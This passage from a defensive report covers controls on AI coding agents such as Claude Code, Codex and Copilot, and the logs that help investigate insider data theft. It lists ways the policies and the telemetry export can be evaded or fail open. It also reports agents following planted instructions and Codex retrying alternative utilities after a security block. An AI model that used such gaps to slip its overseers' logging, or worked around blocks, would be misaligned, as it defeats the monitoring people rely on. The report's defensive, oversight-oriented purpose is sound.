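| Refuse to start without a fresh copy of the policy | Blocking the download gets her no session at all. |

Suppose Nora again asks her agent to copy the customer file to her private storage account. The sandbox blocks the connection because the storage service isn't on the firm's list, and she gets no prompt to approve it. Her request and the failed command go to the log store. If the firm uses the same storage service for its own work, it will be on the list and the upload may succeed, so restrictions on accounts matter too. Only limits outside the agent can stop her from running the copy herself.

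The first time server-delivered settings introduce the log address in an interactive session, Claude Code shows a dialog naming the setting and exits if the developer rejects it. This seems good for an employer with nothing to hide, since Nora learns where her session records go and can't work unlogged by refusing. If the address changes later, the new one takes effect only when she next launches Claude Code. Sessions already open keep using the old address, so the administrator should keep the old collector running or ask people to restart.

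The example leaves vendor telemetry on. An administrator can turn it off for everyone with one managed value, but that value also stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags, the remote switches that turn features on. Without them, developers lose Remote Control and no longer get auto mode by default. A firm that opts out of telemetry should therefore ban bypass mode first, as it should before deliberately turning off auto mode.

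Cowork relies on its own allow rules to save files in the folders a user connects, so it reports those writes as blocked when only managed rules are honoured. Adding a managed allow rule for the folders fixes this.

The people who can edit the policy are insiders as well. Anthropic restricts the console's policy page to an organisation's Owners, and its audit log records the account and device responsible for each change, with references to the old and new values. Copilot's server policy is a file in a repository, so every change has an author and the firm can require a colleague's review. Review is a better safeguard than a log because it happens before the change takes effect. For device policies, the management software's change log serves the same purpose as Anthropic's audit log.

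### What Codex and Copilot let a firm fix

GitHub built most of its controls over about six weeks in mid-2026. *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* announced the first governance control in GitHub's enterprise settings, a ban on bypass mode, on 17 June. *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) followed on 1 July. A week later GitHub added delivery through device management and protected files, and let administrators fix where telemetry goes. GitHub (2026) extended the settings to the Copilot app and the cloud agent on 27 July.

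| | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| What a firm can forbid | Bypass mode, personal permission rules, unlisted domains, other organisations' logins, old versions | Approvals set to "never", full access, live web search, unlisted domains, unapproved MCP servers | Bypass mode, automatic approval of safe commands, remote control, running without a sandbox, unapproved MCP servers |
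| Whether it can fix the export | Yes | As a default that Codex reapplies at each launch | Yes, including how much content it captures |
| What happens when the policy download fails | The last saved policy applies, or none on a new machine; a firm can choose to block startup | Codex continues without the cloud policy | The last saved policy applies; a firm can choose to restrict or block Copilot |
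| What the vendor says the policy does not cover | Other organisations' accounts, other model providers, old or modified clients, other tools | Cloud policy covers only people signed in through ChatGPT on a Business or Enterprise plan | Machines that never receive the file, and people whose licence comes from elsewhere |

OpenAI separates requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which are starting values. Two lines of requirements are enough to block `--yolo`, one listing the permitted approval policies and the other the permitted sandbox modes. If a developer's choice conflicts with them, Codex falls back to a permitted value and tells the developer. A managed rule against reading certain files also restricts Codex to sandboxed modes, so that it can enforce the rule. On Windows, the file rule doesn't cover programs that a command starts, so secrets there are better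 kept in a vault.

OpenAI's example puts the export among the defaults. Developers can't override a default with launch options, but OpenAI says they can change it during a session, until Codex reapplies it at the next start. A firm using Codex should therefore treat its export as less secure than its ban on full access. If the firm restricts logins to the company workspace, as OpenAI does, it can fall back on the Compliance Platform's record.

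Copilot's telemetry control is more useful to an investigator than Claude Code's. One setting adds the developer's GitHub account, the account on the computer and the machine's name to the export without collecting any prompts or code. In Claude Code, an administrator has to add the machine's name on each computer.

Banning bypass mode doesn't guarantee that a person approves every action, although some vendor wording implies that it does. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* says that the ban ensures a person reviews each command, file access and web request. But GitHub's fuller reference says that the ban leaves "assisted permissions" available, a mode in which safe commands run without manual approval, and that a separate setting controls this mode. Claude Code's ban also leaves auto mode on. People catch few dangerous commands at a prompt, so leaving an automated reviewer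 in place is probably the better outcome, but a firm shouldn't tell its auditors that a human approved every action.

### When the policy does not load

A control fails open if the tool keeps running without it, and fails closed if the tool stops. Claude Code downloads the server's policy at startup and checks for changes every hour. If the startup download fails, it uses its last saved copy. On a machine that has never had a copy, the server policy fails open and Claude Code starts without it, although any device policy still applies. Claude Code warns the user in both cases, but the user may be the person the policy is meant to restrict.

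The setting `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` makes Claude Code exit if it can't fetch the policy at startup. Sign-in commands still work, so a developer with an expired login can renew it. The setting seems to add little disruption when a firm connects to Anthropic directly, because the model and the policy share an address and an outage that blocks the policy will usually stop the work as well. An administrator should also deliver the setting through device management, because a new laptop needs it before the first policy download. If an hourly check fails, a running session continues with the policy it already has.

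OpenAI says that Codex applies its cloud requirements "on a best-effort basis". Codex first looks for a valid saved copy of the policy, which is signed to discourage casual editing. If it finds none, it tries several times to download the policy, and if that fails, it continues without it. Some 2026 builds of the command-line program refuse to load instead, so an administrator should test the version the firm runs. The simpler remedy is to put the same requirements in the system file or the macOS device policy, neither of which depends on a download.

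Copilot normally relies on a saved policy for up to an hour, and can fall back on an older one if the next download fails. If an administrator turns on GitHub's option with the same name as Anthropic's, a failed download makes the command-line agent and the Copilot app restrict the affected operations, and VS Code blocks Copilot's features until a download succeeds.

A typing error can also leave a firm without part of its policy. Claude Code drops a managed value it cannot read and enforces the rest. For a short list of restrictions it applies the strictest value instead, so a garbled organisation identifier in the login rule locks every developer out until someone corrects it. The ban on bypass mode is not on Anthropic's list, which suggests that a misspelt ban has no effect. Copilot's command-line agent is safer here because it treats any value it doesn't recognise for that setting as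 a ban. Claude Code's minimum-version rule fails open by design, so that a bad update can't stop a whole firm from working. Running `claude doctor` on a test machine before the rollout lists the entries that Claude Code dropped.

### Where the vendors draw the line

Anthropic describes server-managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". Nora's copy of Claude Code downloads the policy and applies it to itself, so the control is only as reliable as the laptop, the login and the program. Anthropic says a user on an unmanaged device can bypass the settings without administrator rights.

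Device management solves that problem, provided developers are not administrators of their own laptops. Developers who are administrators can edit the policy, and the management software then has to restore it on a schedule. The firm should also let only managed laptops connect to its repository and database. Nora could still install an agent on her home computer, but the agent would have no company data to work on.

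A developer can also avoid the policy by signing in with a different account, because the server sends it only to members of the firm's organisation. The login rule in the example prevents this on a managed laptop. Anthropic also offers Tenant Restrictions, which a firm applies on its network to limit which organisations' accounts its users can reach. For Copilot, the policy depends on which organisation's licence the developer uses. Someone with licences from several organisations has to select the employer's as the one to bill, so an administrator should check that setting when a developer seems to have no policy.

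Different or outdated software causes a third kind of gap. Versions of Claude Code that predate server-managed settings don't fetch them, and a modified copy can ignore any control inside the program. Setting a minimum version handles slightly old copies, but it presumably does nothing for a copy too old to recognise the setting, which device management has to remove. GitHub goes further for sandbox rules. Adding them to a policy blocks connections from clients too old to enforce them. None of this restricts a different agent, because Claude Code's settings govern only Claude Code. Controls on which programs a laptop may run can help restrict other agents, as can limits outside the agent.

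The fourth case is often legitimate. Claude Code fetches server settings only when it connects directly to Anthropic, so a firm that buys the same models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft doesn't get them. Such a firm can still use device policies, and it can also run a gateway, a server between developers' tools and the model provider. Anthropic's version signs developers in, sends each group its own policy and fails closed at startup without any extra setting.

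A gateway is most useful when it alone holds the firm's keys to the model provider. Nora's tools can then use the firm's models only through the gateway, and the firm can log her requests there as well as on her laptop. She could still use her own key for another service, so the firm also has to block direct connections from work machines to model providers.

### Limits that no flag can change

Network limits outside the client don't depend on any agent's settings. When a program on Nora's laptop tries to reach a storage service, the connection has to pass through the firm's filter, which checks the destination against a list kept off the laptop, so launch flags can't change it. The check is the same whether the request comes from Claude Code in manual mode, Codex with `--yolo`, a modified agent or a command Nora types herself.

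The network limits built into the coding agents are weaker. OpenAI's internal list of permitted destinations works through a proxy that is part of Codex, and the list in the example policy works through Claude Code's sandbox. Both stop an agent that has made a mistake or followed a planted instruction, but neither covers a program that Nora runs outside the agent. Copilot's list is weaker still on Windows, where GitHub says the sandbox relies on programs respecting its proxy settings, whereas on macOS and Linux it blocks programs that try to connect directly. An external filter therefore matters most for firms that run Copilot on Windows.

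Scoped credentials hold for the same reason. A scoped credential is a login that gives access only to what a task needs, and the database checks it on every query. To repair the nightly report, Nora's agent needs to know which accounts exist and which ones the report left out, but not customers' addresses or telephone numbers. If the firm gives the agent a login that can read only account numbers and status, a query for contact details fails in every permission mode. The 40,000 rows read at 14:05 would then have been worth little to a competitor. Similarly, a repository login that can propose changes but not publish them limits the damage from a bad push.

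These limits also have to cover Nora's own access, since the narrow login is useless if her agent can find a broader password on her laptop. Short-lived logins from a vault prevent that. Some developers need broad access, and for them the firm has to rely more on its records.

Outbound limits cover a laptop at home only if its traffic still passes through the firm's network or if the filter runs on the laptop under device management. They don't stop someone copying files to a USB drive, though device management can disable the port. They also don't catch an upload to a private account with an approved service, unless the firm restricts accounts as well. Strict lists also hinder developers, who regularly need a new package or documentation site. A firm that takes a week to approve one will push people towards personal laptops, where it has neither a filter nor a log. Approving routine requests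 the same day is an easy way to keep the work on managed machines.

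## What endpoint, network and service records show

When an agent runs on a managed laptop, the firm has several records that don't depend on the agent's own logging. Security software on the laptop records which programs run. The firm's network equipment records connections, and the model provider, the login service and the database keep their own logs. If Nora's organisation export was off on the afternoon the customer file left, an investigator could still work out most of what happened from these records, but would learn much less about why.

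### Sensors on the laptop

An endpoint sensor is security software that runs on a laptop and reports to the firm's security team. It usually records each program that starts, the program that launched it, its command-line options, and many of the files and connections it opens. If Nora's agent copied the file with rclone, the sensor would record Claude Code starting a shell and the shell starting rclone, with a command that named the file and the storage account. Turning off the export wouldn't affect these records, because the sensor is a separate program with its own connection to the security team.

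The sensor also records what a command does after it starts, which the harness and the provider's log do not. Sysdig, which sells this kind of monitoring, describes a session in which the developer saw one response while the operating system recorded 64 program starts and several outgoing connections. If the report script had also sent the file somewhere, the sensor would probably have recorded it.

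The sensor normally doesn't record what Nora asked for, so the chain of programs would look the same whether she requested the copy or a planted comment triggered it. The sensor also covers only the machines it runs on, so it misses sessions on a personal laptop or on the vendor's servers. A developer with administrator rights might be able to interfere with it, which is a good reason to withhold those rights and to follow up when a sensor stops reporting.

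Sensors can easily find launch flags. Elastic's published detection rule *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* checks newly started programs every five minutes for options that loosen approvals in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and two other agents. Splunk's *Linux Auditd AI CLI Permission Override Activated* runs a similar check on Linux's built-in audit log.

A command-line flag only roughly indicates how much oversight a session had. Elastic's rule also matches Codex sessions with approvals set to "never", which may still run in a sandbox, and Copilot sessions that skip only the check on web addresses. It would presumably miss a Claude Code session that took bypass mode from the developer's settings instead of a flag. The permission mode in the export identifies such a session, and a managed ban on bypass mode prevents it.

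Elastic rates a match as medium severity and warns that every matching start produces an alert. Since a quarter of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, a firm that allows it would get many alerts. Elastic's recommended response includes replacing the keys and cloud credentials that the user's account could reach. That makes sense if the session accessed something it shouldn't have, but it is excessive for a flag alone.

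Agents also set off rules written to catch attackers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers a week in June 2026 and counts alerts on Windows machines where a coding agent had started the suspicious program. Credential theft rules accounted for 56.2% of alerts from rules that block an action, counted per machine. The most common of these rules fires when a program decrypts login data stored in the browser. In the example Sophos gives, an add-on that lets Claude Code operate a browser decrypted this data, almost certainly as part of its normal function.

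In another case, Codex tried to download Python from its official site. When Sophos blocked the Windows utility it was using, Codex tried variations and then a different utility. Sophos points out that such persistence once distinguished a human intruder from a simple script. Sophos's figures don't show how often agents cause alarms, because they leave out machines where an agent ran without causing any, and the company calls the data a first pass. It expects to adjust some rules and keep others, since a program that dumps stored passwords is risky whoever started it. Employers should also treat such a program as risky whoever started it, because a careless agent can expose those passwords without its user's help.

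### The signals DTEX published

DTEX ran simulations in which testers instructed Claude Cowork from a phone, and identified fifteen patterns to use in its detections. Most appeared across the simulations, but some, such as those for archiving and exfiltration, appeared only when the agent took those actions. The advisory describes four detections in detail.

| What the sensor looks for | What a match shows | Where it falls short |
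| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Cowork starting the Claude Code program with a characteristic set of options | A Cowork session is running | Every session matches, so it says little where the firm allows Cowork |
| Cowork checking for other coding tools on the computer and updating its session files | The agent is working through a request | It doesn't show the request, and an update to Cowork could remove the pattern |
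| Claude's Chrome extension contacting Anthropic | An agent is working in the browser | This is ordinary traffic where the firm has approved the extension |
| Messages asking the model to find buttons and fields on a web page | The agent's steps and aims, nearly word for word | The sensor has to be able to read the traffic, and instructions typed on a phone are missing |

DTEX acknowledges that the consistency that makes Cowork easy to recognise also adds noise and makes detection less effective where an organisation permits the tool. It recommends comparing matches with the organisation's policy. If a firm allows only engineers to use Cowork and forbids using it with cloud services, analysts can list the non-engineers who use it and the engineers whose agents open Salesforce. This is useful for finding policy breaches but doesn't show that anyone took data.

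File reads were harder to detect. DTEX suggests its sensors may have missed the files Cowork archived because Claude worked from context it already had, but says this needs more testing. Windows attributed the archive to itself because the component that reports new files doesn't preserve the name of the program that wrote them.

These gaps matter for one of DTEX's existing rules, which links a file upload in Outlook to an earlier read of the file so that an analyst can see its folder and sensitivity label. If the read wasn't recorded, the rule presumably can't make that link. An investigator can look for the missing reads in the document store's log or the provider's transcript.

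DTEX concludes in its summary of the tests that "agentic AI changes execution, not observability". That is too strong, because the instructions and the list of files were both lost in the same tests. DTEX also has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the sensors. It does acknowledge that instructions from a phone leave a gap in attribution.

### Network logs

A network log records which machine connected to which address, when, and how much data it sent. For Nora, it shows 40 megabytes going to the storage service at 14:10. Nothing she changes in Claude Code affects this record, provided her traffic passes through the firm's network or a managed filter. The log usually lacks the content because the connection is encrypted. To see the content, a firm has to route traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. The proxy could recognise the customer file, but it would also read employees'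 private messages unless the firm exempts them.

Upload volume is a poor signal of exfiltration in traffic to the model provider. The harness resends the whole conversation at each step, so a long, legitimate session can upload a lot of data. The archive in DTEX's second simulation would look like another large upload. Alerts on large transfers work better for destinations where developers have little reason to send data.

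The log also doesn't normally identify the program that made the connection, so analysts need the endpoint record as well. Elastic describes a July 2026 investigation that started from both a set of endpoint alerts and the reputation of a web address that a program running under a coding agent had contacted. Both led to the same computer, and together they let the analysts reconstruct a single sequence of events. Elastic says validation was the hard part, because the same set of alerts can involve trusted agents, destinations with legitimate uses and serious outcomes.

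### The provider and the login service

The provider's log is normally the only independent record of what Nora asked the agent to do. Turning off her telemetry export doesn't affect this log, as long as the firm has switched on Anthropic's Compliance API and she uses her company login.

Investigators can still misread Anthropic's transcripts, which show a project's standing instruction file as ordinary user text. A sentence that someone planted in that file could therefore look like something Nora typed. Comparing the transcript with the file's history in the repository would settle the question. The transcripts also omit the model's reasoning and the partial text of any reply the user interrupts. If the client supplies an earlier reply that Anthropic can't match to its own records, the transcript marks it as unverified.

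Insider investigations often concern people who have left the organisation. Once someone leaves, Anthropic no longer returns their email address with their sessions, though it keeps the user identifier. A firm should therefore save a list matching identifiers to names before it closes an account.

Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) correctly points out that these logs cannot confirm whether anyone properly granted the agent's access. The firm's own access system should record who gave Nora, and so her agent, access to the customer table and when.

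The provider keeps a separate record of account activity. Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes an activity feed in which an event can include the user's account, network address and browser or program. The feed covers logins, administrative changes and the creation of API keys. Sign-ins from an unfamiliar address would help show that someone else was using Nora's account. A new API key is worth checking because Claude Code sessions that run on a key don't appear among the transcripts. The firm can prevent this by accepting only company logins.

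In December 2025 OpenAI added similar logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and Codex usage, which it delivers within minutes as files that nobody can alter. According to OpenAI's *Governance*, the Codex records include the prompt, the reply, the user and the time, but OpenAI keeps them for at most 30 days, so a firm should copy them to its own store as they arrive. The records exclude sessions that use an API key.

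All these logs are for reviewing events afterward. Anthropic also offers inference hooks, which send each prompt they cover to the firm's own security server, where it can be refused before the model answers. A hook could stop a request to copy the customer table to a private account, but it would also give the firm another copy of its employees' prompts to protect.

### The systems that hold the data

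The database, the document store and the customer system can each record which account opened what, and when. Their logs don't depend on the laptop or the agent, so they also cover someone using Nora's password on another computer. They are usually the best way to assess the damage. From the database log, the firm can identify the 40,000 rows that Nora's account read at 14:05 and work out which customers to warn.

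These records are much worse at showing who was responsible, because the agent uses Nora's login. In DTEX's Salesforce simulation, the agent also avoided the login checks that often stop automated tools, because it worked inside the user's existing session. If the agent had a separate login, its actions could be told apart from Nora's in these logs.

These logs also don't show later copying. If Nora downloaded the customer table in March for legitimate work and uploaded it in June, the database logs show only the download. The upload appears in the endpoint and network records.

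### How OpenAI recovers the reason for an action

When an endpoint alert involves Codex, OpenAI has its AI triage agent read the session's logs before people review the case. The logs include the original request, tool calls, results, approvals and any network policy decisions. OpenAI gives no figures on how often the agent's analysis is right. The logs may also contain text planted in the session, which could mislead the triage agent too, so the human review is worth keeping.

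If the Codex export were off, the endpoint alert would still arrive, and reviewers could still read the prompts and replies for up to 30 days through OpenAI's Compliance Platform. But they would apparently lack records of approvals and of the network policy's decisions. They might know that the user asked to send a file to an outside address, but not whether the user saw the command that sent it.

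If the session had also used an API key, the prompts would be missing from that platform too. The reviewers would have the alert, the chain of programs and the network log, and would have to ask the user for the rest. OpenAI avoids this by requiring Codex users to sign in through ChatGPT.

### Which record answers which question

The table assumes that the agent's own export is missing.

| Question | Endpoint sensor | Network log | Provider and login records | Log of the data system |
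| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Did a coding agent run? | Yes | Only that the laptop contacted a model provider | Yes, with the company login | No |
| Did it start in bypass mode? | Usually, from the launch flag | No | No | No |
| What did the user ask for? | Only if it can read messages to the provider | Only if the firm inspects traffic | Yes, with the company login | No |
| What did the agent read? | Many files, but not always in Cowork | No | Text that reached the model | Yes, for data in that system |
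| Did data leave, and where to? | Often, from the command and its connections | Yes, with the volume | The command, if the agent proposed it | Only that an account downloaded it |
| Did the agent run the command? | Usually, from the chain of programs | No | Yes, if the command is in the transcript | Only if the agent has its own login |
| Was someone else using the account? | Whether the activity was on the user's laptop | Whether the traffic came from the user's laptop | Sign-ins from unfamiliar addresses | Sometimes, if it records addresses |

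A firm that can afford only a few of these should probably start with the data system and network logs, because they show what it has lost. The provider's log is the next most useful, since it normally contains the request.

### What an employer may record

The prompts employees write at work usually have their names attached. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how employers can use such data. According to *KI am Arbeitsplatz*, an article in the German business magazine Agitano, there is no blanket ban on monitoring, but whether it is lawful depends on its purpose and on whether it is necessary and proportionate.

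Nora's firm can easily justify recording that a session ran in bypass mode. Recording the text of every prompt is harder to justify, because prompts show how she works hour by hour and may contain private matters. The firm would have a better case for storing the text if it opened it only when another record, such as that of the 14:10 upload, gave it a reason to.

Regulators might treat an AI assistant's logs as employee monitoring. Norway's data protection authority examined the use of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, at the university NTNU. Its report, *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), concluded that the assistant's log of prompts and answers probably falls under Norway's ban on monitoring employees' use of electronic equipment. A log can count as monitoring even if the employer never intended it to. Relevant factors include how much the log contains, how long the employer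 keeps it, and how much of the working day it reveals.

The ban has exceptions for running the network and for detecting or investigating security breaches. *Copilot med personvernbriller på* says that the security exception depends on the log's actual purpose, and that the employer must still collect no more than it needs. A firm that logs prompts for security should therefore record that purpose before it starts and not use the log later to rate productivity.

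NTNU's rules for chat logs, described in its *Copilot*, are a useful model. Only operations and security employees in the IT department can access the logs, and they must activate their access in three steps. The system permanently records each access. Approved reasons for access include security incidents and legal orders, and NTNU prohibits using the logs to control staff or to support decisions about individuals. A firm investigating insiders could not adopt that prohibition unchanged, but it could require a named suspicion and a second person's approval before anyone reads an employee's prompts.

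Legal 500's *Workplace Data Privacy And AI Update No. 8, October 2026* (2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority fined a manufacturer for opening employees' work email outside the "defensive controls" that Italian rules allow. It also reports that the British government has consulted on whether employers should have to consult and negotiate with workers' representatives about monitoring technology.

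In Germany, works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, already have a strong say over workplace monitoring. The law covers "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", as translated by IOE, an employers' organisation. German courts interpret "designed" broadly, so a system only has to be suitable for monitoring, according to the law-firm alliance Ius Laboris. An export that ties prompts to names almost certainly qualifies, whatever the firm plans to do with it. The employer can't then go ahead without the works council's consent or an agreement, according to Employment Law Worldview, a legal blog.

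In 2024, a Hamburg court found that an employer did not need its works council's agreement to let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The law firm Bird & Bird draws the same conclusion for voluntary use of private accounts, but warns that confidential information could become public that way. An employer that takes this route to avoid negotiating also gives up the provider's log, because the sessions belong to the employees' own accounts. If it wants records it can use in an investigation, it should negotiate an agreement that covers what it logs, who can read the logs and when it deletes them.

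ÖGB (2026), Austria's trade union federation, says employers there need an agreement with the works council for monitoring that affects human dignity. It was objecting to Anthropic's Smart Reports, which analyse how employees use Claude and can show which uses look inefficient or private. Anthropic leaves the feature off by default, hides names unless an administrator allows otherwise, and logs each time a viewer reveals them. These protections are sensible, but ÖGB's worry is reasonable because the employer decides whether to allow names. An insider investigation has little need for productivity reports, so a firm can leave them off.

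ÖGB also notes that the GDPR generally protects employees from fully automated decisions with serious effects, and that the EU's AI Act treats certain systems that influence dismissals or evaluate behaviour as high-risk. A triage agent whose findings can lead to someone's dismissal might count as high-risk. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties for personnel management to 2 December 2027, according to Agitano. Human review of the kind OpenAI describes would help a firm meet both sets of rules, provided the reviewers actually examine the evidence.

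The United States is more permissive. It has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, although some states, including New York, require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. Carolan (2026), in *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, reports that in April Meta told its American staff it would log every mouse movement, click and keystroke on their work computers and take periodic screenshots. Meta told employees who asked that they could not opt out. It exempted staff in Europe, where privacy law does not allow this.

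Meta wanted the data to train AI agents and said it would not use it to manage performance. Its plan therefore shows how much an American employer feels able to collect, but not what security requires. A firm with developers in the United States and Europe can set a separate logging policy for each group, for example through a gateway.

### Secrets in the logs

Redacting the organisation export doesn't remove passwords and customer data from the other records. If an agent reads a configuration file ten times, as in the case NordLayer described, the provider's log may hold ten copies of the file's passwords. An endpoint sensor that records full command lines also records any password typed into a command, and a proxy that inspects traffic may store whole prompts.

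Anthropic warns that an error message in Cowork's export sometimes repeats part of the request that caused it, so content can also appear where an administrator doesn't expect it. It recommends filtering such messages at the collector, the program that receives events before they reach the log store, and gives similar advice about the tool details in Claude Code's export.

Filtering works best on passwords and keys with a recognisable format. It is much less reliable for customer names or source code, and a filter that removes file names and destinations also removes evidence an investigator needs. A firm can reduce the problem by giving agents short-lived credentials, so that a password copied into a log has often expired before anyone reads it. It can also keep prompt text for less time than metadata, as long as the text outlasts a typical investigation.

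The firm should also monitor the people who can read the logs, because an analyst with access to everyone's prompts could collect more secrets in an afternoon than Nora could from one database. It should record each search in a log that the analysts cannot edit. Anthropic's activity feed does part of this for the audit log, recording each time someone starts or downloads an export.

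## Finding missing telemetry and judging alerts

Those other records help only if somebody notices that the export is missing. The log store receives no events from a developer who has switched the export off, but it also receives none from a developer on holiday. To tell them apart, a firm has to compare the export with a count that doesn't depend on it.

### When silence is a warning

MITRE ATT&CK's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) covers people who turn off security software or interfere with the delivery of its logs. It lists an "abnormal absence of expected telemetry" as one sign of this. It mainly recommends checking periodically that every machine that should report to the central console is doing so.

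Insiders also disable security tools, according to *Identifying and Mitigating Threats*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that works with MITRE's catalogue. The center says participating organisations found the insider techniques it lists in their own case files, but the list doesn't show how often insiders used each one.

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's (ODNI) *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019) calls for national security systems to send an alert within ten seconds of a logging failure, which it describes as an "effective blind spot". The general version of this control in NIST's catalogue, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, lets each organisation choose its own time limit.

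An alarm that goes off after ten seconds without telemetry makes sense for a server that should always be logging. On Nora's laptop it would go off repeatedly, because her agent sends nothing while she is in a meeting. Missing telemetry from her laptop matters only when another record, such as a program start, a sign-in or a charge from the provider, shows that the agent was running.

### Measuring telemetry coverage

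Telemetry coverage is the share of agent sessions known from an independent record that also appear in the organisation export:

**coverage = sessions in both records ÷ sessions in the independent record**

Suppose the provider bills Nora's firm for 10,000 sessions in a month, and the export contains 9,400 of them. Coverage is 9,400 ÷ 10,000, or 94%, and 600 sessions are missing. All figures for her firm in this section are invented. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (2024) includes billing events among the cloud logs it recommends collecting. If the bill shows only the amount of use, the firm can count sessions in the provider's log instead.

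The analyst should match individual sessions, because totals can mislead. If 300 of the 9,400 exported sessions had run through a different provider, only 9,100 would match the bill, and coverage would be 91%. A developer who uses a personal account appears in neither the export nor the bill, so the firm should also calculate coverage against the program starts that its endpoint sensors record.

An overall figure of 94% could mean that every laptop loses about one session in seventeen, or that a few laptops never report at all. Calculating the figure separately for each user and machine shows which. The *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework* (2018), from the US National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), calls for federal agencies to be able to monitor activity on all government devices that their cleared staff can use. A private firm will probably never reach 100%, but it should be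 able to say which machines are missing and why.

### Sorting the missing sessions

At Nora's firm, the 600 missing sessions might divide as follows.

| Cause | Sessions | What points to it | Remedy |
| :--- | ---: | :--- | :--- |
| Old client | 260 | The software inventory lists an outdated version | Require a minimum version |
| Network fault or failed settings download | 190 | Many people's events stop at once, or a diagnostic command reports a failed download | Repair the fault and deliver the export settings through device management |
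| Unmanaged device | 140 | The provider has the session, but no managed laptop started the program | Let only managed devices reach company systems |
| Deliberate change | 10 | One person's events stop while the endpoint sensor still records the agent starting | Lock the export settings and ask the person |

An old client can lose events without anyone intending it. In versions of Claude Code before 2.1.217, a developer's own setting could send one kind of data elsewhere even though the administrator had locked the main address. The developer might have set this up for a personal project and forgotten about it.

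The first session on a new laptop can also be missing from the export if it opens before the firm's policy has finished downloading, because export settings take effect only at launch. Users can check the policy's status with `claude doctor`, which since version 2.1.248 shows whether the policy loaded, failed to download or doesn't exist, or whether Claude Code skipped the download.

The ten deliberate cases would be harder to find if the firm had locked only the address that telemetry is sent to. Anthropic warns that developers can still switch off events or metrics (running counts, such as the number of sessions) unless managed settings lock those choices too. When they do, missing telemetry from an up-to-date managed laptop is much less likely to be an accident.

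Even a deliberate change may be harmless. A developer may have meant to turn off vendor telemetry or been testing a log collector. The Australian Signals Directorate lists unexpected log clearing and changes to logging software as examples of anomalous behaviour, but cautions that they may be legitimate and need investigation.

The timing of missing sessions is often more useful than their number. If none of Nora's sessions has arrived since she got a new laptop in May, the laptop is the likely cause. If only her 14:05 session is missing, and her account read 40,000 customer rows at that time, an analyst should look at that session first.

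### Estimating the sessions that nobody counted

Some firms have no complete count to start from, because their developers use several providers or their own API keys. They can estimate the total from two incomplete lists, using a method that began with fish. In the 1890s the Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used it to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord, according to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study that applies it to registers of deaths at work. The formula is:

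**N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of cases on both, and N is the estimated total. At Nora's firm, endpoint sensors recorded 9,000 sessions, the export contains 9,400, and 8,600 are on both lists. The estimated total is 9,000 × 9,400 ÷ 8,600, or about 9,837.

The export contains 8,600 of the 9,000 sessions that the sensors recorded, or 95.6%. If it contains the same share of all sessions, then its 9,400 sessions are 95.6% of about 9,837. The two lists together contain 9,800 different sessions, so by this estimate about 37 are missing from both.

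The provider billed for 10,000 sessions, so 200 appeared in neither the sensor list nor the export. The estimate is too low because sessions missing from one list tend to be missing from the other. The export caught only 800 (80%) of the 1,000 sessions that the sensors missed. A personal laptop has no endpoint sensor and may never have received the export settings, and a network fault can stop both streams.

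The same problem arises in epidemiology. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of how completely doctors and laboratories in Wallonia, Belgium, reported the illness in 2012, used two lists that may have depended on the same microbiologists. It warns that this kind of dependence makes the estimated number of cases too low, so reporting looks more complete than it was. At Nora's firm, the same effect makes coverage look like 95.6% when it is 94%.

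A margin of error doesn't reveal the mistake, because it allows for chance but not for a shared cause. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a slightly adjusted version of the formula with a standard calculation of its variance. Applied to Nora's firm, that calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 9,824 to 9,850, which is narrow and well below 10,000.

The Dutch study lists four conditions for the method: a fixed population, reliable matching, independent lists, and an equal chance of each case appearing on a given list. Missed matches raise the estimate instead. If mismatched clocks made an analyst miss 100 of the 8,600 matches, the estimate would rise to about 9,953, which is closer to the truth, but only by luck. Synchronised clocks and a shared session identifier prevent these missed matches.

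*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, since researchers need a third to test whether the first two are independent. Nora's firm could add its network log of connections to model providers as a third source. With only two lists and good matching, it should treat 9,837 as a likely minimum. The method is weakest for the person the firm most wants to find, since someone who deliberately avoids one record will probably try to avoid the other.

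### Why an alert on bypass mode fails

Matching the records produces a list of odd sessions, and the firm must then decide which are worth investigating. It may be tempted to start with those that used bypass mode, because that is easy to detect.

Suppose Nora's firm has 2,000 developers. In a given month, 400 of them use bypass mode, a realistic share given how common the mode is, and two of those 400 are stealing data. If the firm gets an alert for each person who uses bypass mode, 398 of the 400 alerts will be about honest people, so 0.5% will be correct.

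The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging whether you have found it. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) gives the example of a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions a day that affect ten records each. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless records, about 66% of its alerts are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 2% are real.

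Axelsson reviewed research on operators in power stations and factories, which suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm once about half its warnings were false. An analyst who has checked 50 bypass alerts and found that each was caused by someone in a hurry is unlikely to look closely at the next one, even if a thief caused it.

### What a second signal adds

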